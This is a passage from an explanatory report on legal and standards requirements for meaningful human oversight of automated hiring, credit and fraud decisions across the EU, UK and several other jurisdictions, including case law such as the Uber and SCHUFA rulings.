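The draft has separate clauses on four functions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. The hiring manager disregards a red score by deciding without it, overrides it by inviting the applicant anyway, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection that has already gone out. A safe state matters more in a system like the gas network, where cutting the power could itself cause harm.

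Separating these functions helps because a product can have one and lack another. If the hiring tool emails rejections as soon as it scores applicants, the manager has no chance to override the score and needs a way to reverse the decision. A tester can check for this in an afternoon by running a few invented applicants through the tool.

Automation bias is much harder to test. The draft has one clause on awareness of it and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a demanding test could be the draft's most important addition. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, since DIN's table of contents shows both of them and the next topic starting on page 21. Retrospective review gets about two pages. A short clause could still be strict, for instance if it set a minimum share of errors that test users must catch.

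If the clause only requires providers to have carried out some test, compliance will be easy to check but will prove little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical testing, and warns that checklists may be easy to apply yet fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. A complete checklist is also hard to write, because there is always a more specific item to add, such as the skills a reviewer needs or the longest time a person may spend on oversight. Empirical tests come closer to what matters, but their results depend on whom the provider recruits, how tired they are and how many errors they expect to find. A standard would have to fix such conditions to make the results reproducible, but fixing more of them might make the test less like work in an ordinary office.

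The draft has separate clauses for remote biometric identification, with headings on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent. To support independence, software could hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and a tester could confirm that it does. Another heading covers the reviewers' competency, even though the Commission prefers product requirements. The Act itself, however, requires competent people for this task.

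### Late standards and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the AI Act standards. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive.

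EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, is a quality management standard that covers how a provider organises its governance, documentation and control of a system throughout the system's life. The Commission wanted a new standard because it considered the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for this purpose. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

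EN 18286 changes rather little for human oversight, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that "This standard changes everything". A provider can have excellent procedures for approving and filing its oversight instructions and still sell a tool whose errors nobody catches.

The other requested standards are still in development. The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft from the same month. DIN accepted comments on the oversight draft from 7 August to 7 October. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard in the summer or autumn of 2027, only a few months before providers of stand-alone systems have to comply. Skipping the vote could speed this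 up, but a poor assessment by the Commission would delay it.

One objection to the faster procedure is that it weakens consensus. Most of the committee's experts receive the small group's drafts only "for information and final comments". If a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 leaves the enquiry comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish the automation bias test even if an expert had warned that it was too easy. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers who passed the test would have the presumption of conformity until a better version replaced it.

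CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that it decided on them in consultation with EU-recognised organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. It adds that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that work on the next version starts immediately after publication. This is a reasonable answer on access, because outsiders can comment as before, but it addresses consensus less well, because their comments need not affect the version that providers will use first. The Commission's assessment is still a safeguard, though the Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU procedure and complies with the law.

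### The complaint about transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who was writing the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

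The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for the Commission's own expert groups, would exclude companies that build AI systems and so deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs.

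The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because "independents" could include consultants with undisclosed clients, which was one of the complaint's main concerns, and a headcount does not show who does the drafting. Viewing the results also requires a login.

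The European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asked the Commission for more openness. The Commission's position implies that the public will be entitled to read the oversight standard once the Official Journal cites it, long after the end of the enquiry in which outsiders could have objected to its tests.

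## When data protection law counts human involvement as meaningful

The standards on oversight are still in draft, but data protection law already governs what the ICO's hiring manager does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The restriction may not apply if a person is involved, so employers have a reason to claim that their managers make the decisions. Regulators and courts accept this claim only if the involvement was meaningful, which broadly means that the person had real influence over the decision.

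### What an organisation gains by claiming that a human decided

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) takes two examples from the regulation's recitals: automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

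EU data protection authorities treat the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. An organisation can take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. This intervention is a safeguard for someone the software has already rejected, and it does not make the original rejection a human decision.

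The UK has its own version of the regulation, the UK GDPR. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires an organisation to tell people about a solely automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so the government could change the test without a new Act.

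Falsely claiming that a human made a decision therefore brings a greater benefit in the EU than in the UK. The claim may let an EU employer avoid a prohibition, whereas a UK employer that uses no sensitive data usually avoids only the safeguards. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk class.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported taking decisions automatically in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. The figure could equally mean that organisations overestimate how much their reviewers contribute. In another survey the ICO cites, 84 per cent of businesses using AI said they check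 its outputs, but this figure is also self-reported.

### Five draft criteria in the UK

The ICO's test for meaningful human involvement has five criteria, which the ICO describes as non-exhaustive. The test appears in its draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

For human involvement to be meaningful, a reviewer has to assess the decision before the organisation applies it, while the result can still change. Designing the system does not count, and neither does only entering the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and a person reviews a limit only if the customer challenges it. The ICO finds no meaningful involvement because the decision has already taken effect by then.

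The reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. These criteria overlap, but an organisation can meet one without the other. A hiring manager with formal permission to invite any applicant cannot influence the outcome if the file arrives after the software has filled every interview slot. An adviser whose comments usually sway the manager has influence, but cannot change the decision without the manager's agreement.

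The ICO expects reviewers to be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. For the hiring tool, this would include knowing which kinds of good applicants it tends to mark red. A certificate in general AI awareness would be weak evidence that a reviewer knows this.

Finally, the reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. In an example from the ICO, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. A manager who saw only the flag would have a much weaker claim to it.

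Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision. The ICO says ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If a manager reads only one in ten red applications, the other nine rejections are still solely automated.

The ICO also says that organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved". It uses "must" for the timing of the involvement but "should" for the record, so record-keeping looks more like an expectation than a separate legal duty. A record of "how" the human was involved still needs to show more than that someone clicked a button, though the ICO does not prescribe a format.

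None of the five criteria mentions time or workload, which are obvious conditions for meaningful involvement. The ICO could still argue that an overloaded manager can't really take the relevant data into account.

The guidance is still a draft, on which the ICO has consulted. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the regulator still listed its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.

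### What Dutch and EU guidance adds

The Dutch data protection authority published a consultation draft of its guidance on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. It published the final text on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The final text keeps the draft's four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance.

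The heading "human" in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers what a person can contribute that an algorithm cannot. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, software treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma.

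These examples suggest a more demanding test than the ICO's, which asks the reviewer to consider the data and factors on which the decision was based. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be free to add facts that the algorithm never had, and warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if they have no room to do so. Suppose the HR manager in the ICO's example checks the clocking-in data carefully but is not allowed to ask the employee for an explanation. That review might count as meaningful in Britain but not in the Netherlands.

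That freedom has limits. The Dutch authority points out that reviewers have their own biases, that asking people for more information can itself affect them, and that data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need.

Under technology and design, the consultation draft covers automation bias and its opposite, excessive distrust of algorithms, as well as screen layout and the order in which information appears. Under process, it covers workload, which the ICO leaves out, along with timing, authority and support. Under governance, it covers implementation, training, testing and monitoring. The authority does not intend the document as a checklist, because not every point suits every process.

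The EDPS checklist of May 2026 turns many of these broad criteria into things an inspector could look for. The EU institutions that use it follow a separate but similar data protection regulation. To show that reviewers have authority, an institution can state in their task description that they may override the system, and can let them halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. To show that reviewers have time, it can set a maximum workload for each shift. It can also have two people independently oversee high-stakes decisions, and document how often they disagree.

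The EDPS also considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to be badly designed and unfit for use until it is fixed. A high override rate can therefore help show that reviewers think for themselves, but it can also show that the institution should not be using the system.

### Who has to prove it

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in the hiring case is normally the employer. The UK GDPR has the same rule. Neither version specifies what evidence of human involvement would suffice, so the best guidance comes from disputes over such evidence.

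In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the supposed human decision-maker worked for another company. SCHUFA calculated credit scores for lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA would not give the details and argued that the lenders made the decisions. But the German court hearing the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

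As Rijo explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, which produced the score, could therefore not rely on the mere existence of a decision-maker at the bank. The same reasoning might apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, although the case was about credit. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

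The Amsterdam courts had to examine Uber's internal review team after four drivers sued the company for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports Uber's defence that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal.

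In March 2021, the court of first instance accepted the two employees' decision as human intervention. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that both had to agree. Procedure partly explains the outcome. EU Law Analysis (2021) discusses how Dutch civil courts treat a statement that the other party does not contest, and a driver would find it hard to contest an account of what happened inside Uber's risk team.

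The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more demanding, and on 4 April 2023 it decided that Uber had infringed Article 22 for three of the four drivers. Uber said its risk team in Cracow had investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

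The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said that staff had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute it. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber had the same software, team and protocols in all four cases. An auditor would call the protocols evidence of design and the interview evidence of operation. An interview is one way to show that a reviewer considered something beyond the software's signal, but a dated note of the other facts the reviewer checked might have served as well, so it doesn't follow that a company must interview everyone.

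Lawyers have debated whether the ruling changed the burden of proof. In Dutch civil cases, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, raise the possibility that the court partly reversed this rule. A narrower reading is that the drivers alleged automation and Uber failed to rebut the allegation with facts that only Uber had. The practical result is similar under both readings. A company that relies on its reviewers has to be able to show what they did, which fits Article 5(2).

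On the same day, the court decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. London drivers wanted Ola to explain its algorithms, including one that estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. In 2021, the lower court had treated Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated because Ola had not shown that anyone intervened first.

The appeal ruling matters mainly for access to evidence. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of the Uber and Ola rulings, reports that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For those decisions, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons, and trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

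This limit makes a false claim of human involvement harder to expose, because a driver may need information about the algorithm to show that the human review was symbolic, but is entitled to it only if the review was symbolic. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and prefers a broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. The AI Act has since partly filled this gap, at least on paper, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people take based on certain high-risk systems.

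Uber lost again in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined it 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for giving drivers inadequate information. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked on it with the Dutch. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and when it blocked or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

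Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that the suspensions for suspected fraud were brief and that the fine was disproportionate, since it had removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

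Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, that would not refute the finding on temporary blocks. A blocked driver loses income immediately, so the block can itself be a significant decision. A review before permanent removal comes too late to count as human involvement in the block. Companies that automate a process in stages therefore need evidence of human involvement at every stage that significantly affects someone.

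### A reviewer who always agrees

Suppose a ride-hailing company gives its fraud cases to a trained reviewer with full authority to clear any driver. The reviewer studies the whole file in each of 300 cases and agrees with the software each time because it is correct. Does this review count as meaningful human involvement?

The reviewer meets most of the ICO's criteria by acting before the company closes an account, understanding the system, considering the relevant data and being able to change the result. But the ICO also says a reviewer should assess a decision "to ensure actual impact on the outcome". If this means that some outcomes must change, the reviewer fails, and could pass only by clearing some drivers who had committed fraud. So it makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer would have changed the outcome if the file had shown the software to be wrong.

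The Amsterdam appeal supports this reading. The court found human intervention plausible in the fourth driver's case, even though Uber's staff agreed with the software and closed the account after the interview.

In SCHUFA, near-total agreement between the score and the banks' decisions was part of the case against the agency, but agreement does not by itself show reliance. A bank employee who refuses a loan because the score is low relies on the score, whereas a reviewer who studies a driver's trips and independently concludes that there was fraud can agree with the machine without relying on it.

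The company still has to prove which kind of reviewer it has, and it can't do so with the override rate alone. If the software wrongly accuses one driver in a thousand, and its errors are independent, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 cases contain no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override. If it wrongly accuses one in a hundred, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, and 300 agreements in a row would be suspicious. The company therefore needs a reliable estimate of the software's error rate before it can interpret the reviewer's record.

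Reviewers would provide more direct evidence if they wrote down their conclusions and reasons before seeing the software's verdict. This kind of choice falls under the Dutch heading on the order of data. However, they would then do most of the work that the software was meant to save. A less demanding option is to do this for a random sample and give all other cases a full review. The ICO's objection to spot checks would not apply, since a person would still review every decision and the sample would only test how independent those reviews were. The EDPS checklist includes a similar exercise, in which operators periodically make decisions without the system's support.

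None of this shows conclusively whether human involvement was meaningful in a particular driver's case. A reviewer who judged the sample independently may still have skimmed that driver's file, so the ICO's request for a record of each decision also matters.

### Is the UK test too narrow?

EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, told the ICO in June that its draft guidance is too narrow because it covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EPIC sees a "massive loophole" when people act solely on a system's conclusion, because someone could press a button while the software makes "all the meaningful decisions".

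The objection is mostly wrong about what the draft says. The ICO says that involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture", so the rules still apply if a person merely presses the button. The objection is stronger as a prediction about practice. The organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewers' involvement is meaningful, and if it decides that it is, it will not offer the safeguards. The rejected applicant may never learn that there was anything to contest. The example of the hiring manager who glances at red applications shows how easily an employer can misjudge this, or find it convenient to do so.

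The law also has a gap that stricter enforcement would not close. A reviewer can meet all five criteria while the software strongly shapes the result, for instance by choosing which facts to put in a summary. The applicant then gets no protection from Articles 22A to 22D, although general data protection rights still apply. The ICO can set a high standard for "meaningful" in its guidance, but it cannot close the gap, because Parliament made the absence of meaningful involvement part of the definition of a solely automated decision.

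The ICO explained its approach in the impact assessment, which it drafted before EPIC commented. It had considered a more ambitious option that would have described different stages of automation and specified which counted as meaningful involvement. It rated this option and its preferred one equally on four of five factors, including risk and public confidence. On the fifth, deliverability, it rated the ambitious option red and the preferred one amber.

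That reasoning is only partly convincing. The ICO had combined the description of stages with a wider review of technical and organisational measures, and its concerns about cost, delay and small organisations were mainly about the review. Those concerns do little to explain why the ICO could not have published a graded list of examples without the review. Such a list would have made it harder for an organisation to overrate a weak form of human involvement.

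EPIC also argues that a right to contest a decision does little for a person whose job has gone to someone else. The ICO partly agrees. It recognises in its assessment that individuals often suffer the consequences when automated decisions go wrong, and it wants a human to intervene before an organisation applies a decision. But the Act allows most solely automated decisions to take effect first, so for those the ICO can insist only on prompt and effective safeguards afterwards. The ICO describes its guidance as an interim solution until it writes the statutory code, where it could still set out degrees of involvement.

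## How oversight rules compare across jurisdictions

Lawmakers outside Europe use much of Europe's language about human oversight, but they give the duty to different people and attach different consequences to it. Most of their rules are also very new. As of December 2026, organisations in California, Colorado and Singapore are preparing for duties that have not started.

### What is in force in December 2026

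South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that assess people for jobs and loans, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The law firm Shin & Kim's newsletter *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) reports that the science ministry will hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in rare cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

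Vietnam's Law 134/2025 took effect on 1 March 2026. According to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field. None of these systems has reached its deadline yet.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and is the oldest of the group. It binds federal departments, not private lenders or employers.

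California and Colorado both regulate "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). The California Office of Administrative Law approved the state's rules in September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*), and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. Colorado's law, SB 189, starts the same day. It is lighter than the 2024 AI Act it replaced, which the state repealed weeks before that act would have applied (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the Colorado law's start.

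The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the draft guidelines, lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls, which suggests that the 2028 date applies to it. The "oversight" required from 2027 probably means supervision of AI risk by a firm's board and senior managers. A bank that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses the bank.

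### The duties side by side

The table shows what each set of rules requires once it applies, with the EU and UK for reference.

| Jurisdiction | Who must arrange oversight | What the reviewer must be able to do | Records, and for how long | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Providers through design, deployers through staffing | Understand, override and stop the system | Logs for at least six months; the provider's technical documentation for ten years | Market surveillance authorities |
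| UK (data protection law) | Any organisation that relies on a person having made the decision | Understand the system, consider the relevant facts and change the result in time | How the person was involved, under draft guidance; no fixed period | The data protection regulator |
| South Korea | Businesses that develop high-impact AI or provide services with it | Intervene when set criteria are met, and stop or change the system immediately | Documents on all safety measures, for five years | The science ministry and, under its guideline, users |
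| Vietnam | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Intervene in the system's decisions and actions | Technical dossiers and logs, as far as inspectors need them; Article 14 sets no number of years | State agencies, but not for business secrets |
| Canada | Federal departments | Make the final decision, at the two highest of four impact levels | A published impact assessment and documented decisions; personal data behind a decision for at least two years, under privacy regulations | The Treasury Board Secretariat; anyone can read the assessment |
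| California | Businesses that want a significant decision to fall outside the ADMT rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | A risk assessment if the ADMT rules apply, for five years or as long as the processing lasts, whichever is longer | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Colorado | Deployers, when a consumer asks after an adverse decision | Review and reconsider the decision | Compliance records for at least three years | The attorney general |
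| Singapore (MAS) | Financial institutions | Oversee AI in proportion to its risk | An inventory of AI uses and risk assessments, in the draft | MAS |

### A Korean employer may owe nothing

In South Korea, the employer in the ICO's hiring example might fall outside the rules. The act regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to provide products or services, but not the "users" who receive those products or services. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on duties for high-impact AI, counts both applicants and the client companies' HR staff as users of a video-interview tool. On that reading, the software company must arrange human supervision, but the employer that rejects applicants need not. A lender differs because it uses AI to provide its own service, and Shin & Kim give loan screening as an example of a regulated service.

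A business that buys an AI system and doesn't substantially change it can rely on the developer's work for risk management, explanations and user protection, but not for human supervision. It must also publish the supervisor's name and contact details, which tells an inspector whom to contact but doesn't show that this person actually supervises the system.

A ministerial notice sets out the details of human supervision. During development, businesses must set criteria for when people intervene and provide a way to do so, such as an emergency stop. During operation, they must plan regular checks for errors and declining performance, and train people in what the system can do. These requirements are worded as obligations, but the act only empowers the minister to recommend that businesses comply with the notice.

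In one of the ministry's examples, a person has to approve any financial transaction of 1 billion won or more before it goes ahead. Under the guideline, a business does not have to watch the system around the clock and can give the job of supervision to existing staff, as long as somebody has clear criteria and the authority to intervene immediately when something goes wrong.

Vietnam, much like the EU, places duties on both providers and deployers. According to the translation on the government's news site (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), providers must design high-risk systems for human oversight, and deployers must preserve people's ability to intervene. The law also prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" oversight mechanisms. An employer that wrote a script to click "reject" in a manager's name would probably break this rule. The rule is harder to apply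 to a manager who clicks after only a glance, because the click is genuine even if the manager used little judgement.

### Whether adding a person changes the rules

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers systems that assist officers, even where the officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer approve each result. Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores each project and assigns it one of four impact levels. Safeguards that a department has already planned can lower the level, because a mitigation score of 80 per cent or more reduces the raw impact score by 15 per cent. Carrying out the measures that the directive then requires for that level does not lower it further.

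The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the assessment before they start using a system, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. Under the April 2024 text, a person has to make the final decision at the higher-stakes levels, III and IV, while software may decide alone at levels I and II. The public can check the assessment, but it describes a plan and doesn't show what officers do with individual files.

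California takes the opposite approach. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business's technology falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes this as a carve-out for human involvement.

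The test resembles the ICO's and has a similar weakness. A business that concludes that its reviewers pass doesn't have to notify anyone under the ADMT rules or do the risk assessment that automated decisions would have triggered, so businesses that rely on human review have to produce the least paperwork about it. UK organisations at least have a general duty to be able to demonstrate compliance with data protection law.

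Colorado's law is broader in scope because it covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which a tool can do even when a person makes the decision. But it treats human review as a remedy, required only if the consumer asks for it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome, such as a mistaken loan refusal, to describe the technology's role in plain language, and the consumer can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

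### Instruments meant to bring the rules together

Several international texts could in principle bring these rules closer together, but only one is a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and Canada have signed. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council members.

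Article 8 of the convention requires these states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks. Article 14 comes closer to requiring evidence, because where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must take measures to have the relevant information documented and provided to the bodies authorised to see it. But both duties fall on governments, so an inspector could not enforce the convention directly against a private lender. Governments also have some freedom in how they deal with private companies.

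The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are a recommendation without legal force. They call for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", and for traceable data, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs afterwards. They do not specify what a reviewer should record.

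The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary, but more specific. Its item MAP 3.5 calls on organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes in accordance with their own policies. This produces evidence, but because organisations set those policies themselves, a lender whose policy allows ten seconds of review per file could document full compliance.

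ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. It is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. Organisations that adopt it must assess risks and impacts, keep documents, run internal audits and have management review the results. An annex lists controls, including event logs and processes for responsible use, and the accompanying guidance refers to human reviewers with the authority to override the system. An organisation can leave out controls if it justifies the omission in writing. Independent auditors can certify compliance, but a certificate covers the management system and does not prove that reviewers catch errors.

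A crosswalk is a table that matches provisions in one text with related provisions in another. NIST has published several, including one with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. The OECD maps other frameworks' provisions to each step of its due diligence guidance for companies, and stresses that the guidance's practical examples are not a complete checklist.

Crosswalks between frameworks save time, but they match topics more reliably than duties. The Korean guideline has one that links each Korean duty to the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. For human supervision, it lists the AI Act's provisions on understanding a system and stopping it, but omits those on automation bias and overriding an output, which are in the same paragraph of Article 14. It also lists NIST's GOVERN 1.7, which concerns taking systems out of service safely. Elsewhere, it describes Article 12 of the AI Act as a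 duty to give clear information about performance and limits, but that article covers automatic logging.

The ministry presents the list as the reference material behind its own guideline. But a Korean company could easily use it to prepare for the European market, and would then build a stop button and overlook the need for a reviewer to be able to reject a single score.

### One lender in three places

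Suppose a large lender finances vans for sole traders in the EU, the UK and California, and uses the same tool everywhere to score applicants. California's ADMT rules generally cover business loans like these to individuals. They would largely not apply to a lender that made only ordinary consumer loans, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that covers most loans for personal or household purposes.

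The lender could use one procedure for all three. A loan officer decides every application before the applicant hears the result. The officer sees the accounts and bank statements as well as the score, and knows what kinds of mistakes the tool makes. The officer also has enough time to read the file and can approve a loan despite a poor score without asking a superior. For each decision, the system records the tool's version, the score, which documents the officer opened and when, the decision, and the officer's reasons. The lender separately keeps evidence of each officer's training, authority and caseload.

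If the tool scores 1,000 applicants and recommends refusing 300, reviewing only the refusals would save money by giving the officers 70 per cent fewer files to read, but software alone would decide the other 700 cases. California's definition of a significant decision covers providing a loan as well as denying one. In Europe, an automatic approval on poor terms could also have a significant effect on a borrower.

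If officers decide all 1,000 cases and use real discretion, the lender has a good argument in each jurisdiction that people made the decisions, but it still has some local duties.

| Place | What the shared procedure achieves | What the lender must still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Keeps the decisions outside the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions; covers much of the AI Act's staffing duty | From December 2027, follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, tell applicants about the tool and explain decisions on request |
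| UK | Meets the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement | Respect general data protection rights, such as access to personal data |
| California | Keeps the decisions outside the ADMT rules | Give refused applicants reasons, on the terms that federal lending law sets |

The EU row has the most remaining duties because the AI Act still applies however good the officers are. The shared record helps with several of these duties, since an officer's written reasons are useful for both an EU explanation and an American refusal notice. The impact assessment is extra work required only in the EU.

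The lender can record the same fields in every jurisdiction, but it may need different deletion dates. EU and UK law prohibit keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so keeping every file for the longest retention period in any jurisdiction could break those laws.

The shared procedure also requires the lender to pay people to decide every case. If the lender wanted the software to decide, it would need different designs for different jurisdictions. The UK would generally allow automated decisions with safeguards. California would require notice and usually either an opt-out or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. In the EU, the lender would first need a legal ground, such as that automation was necessary for the contract.

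### Are the rules converging?

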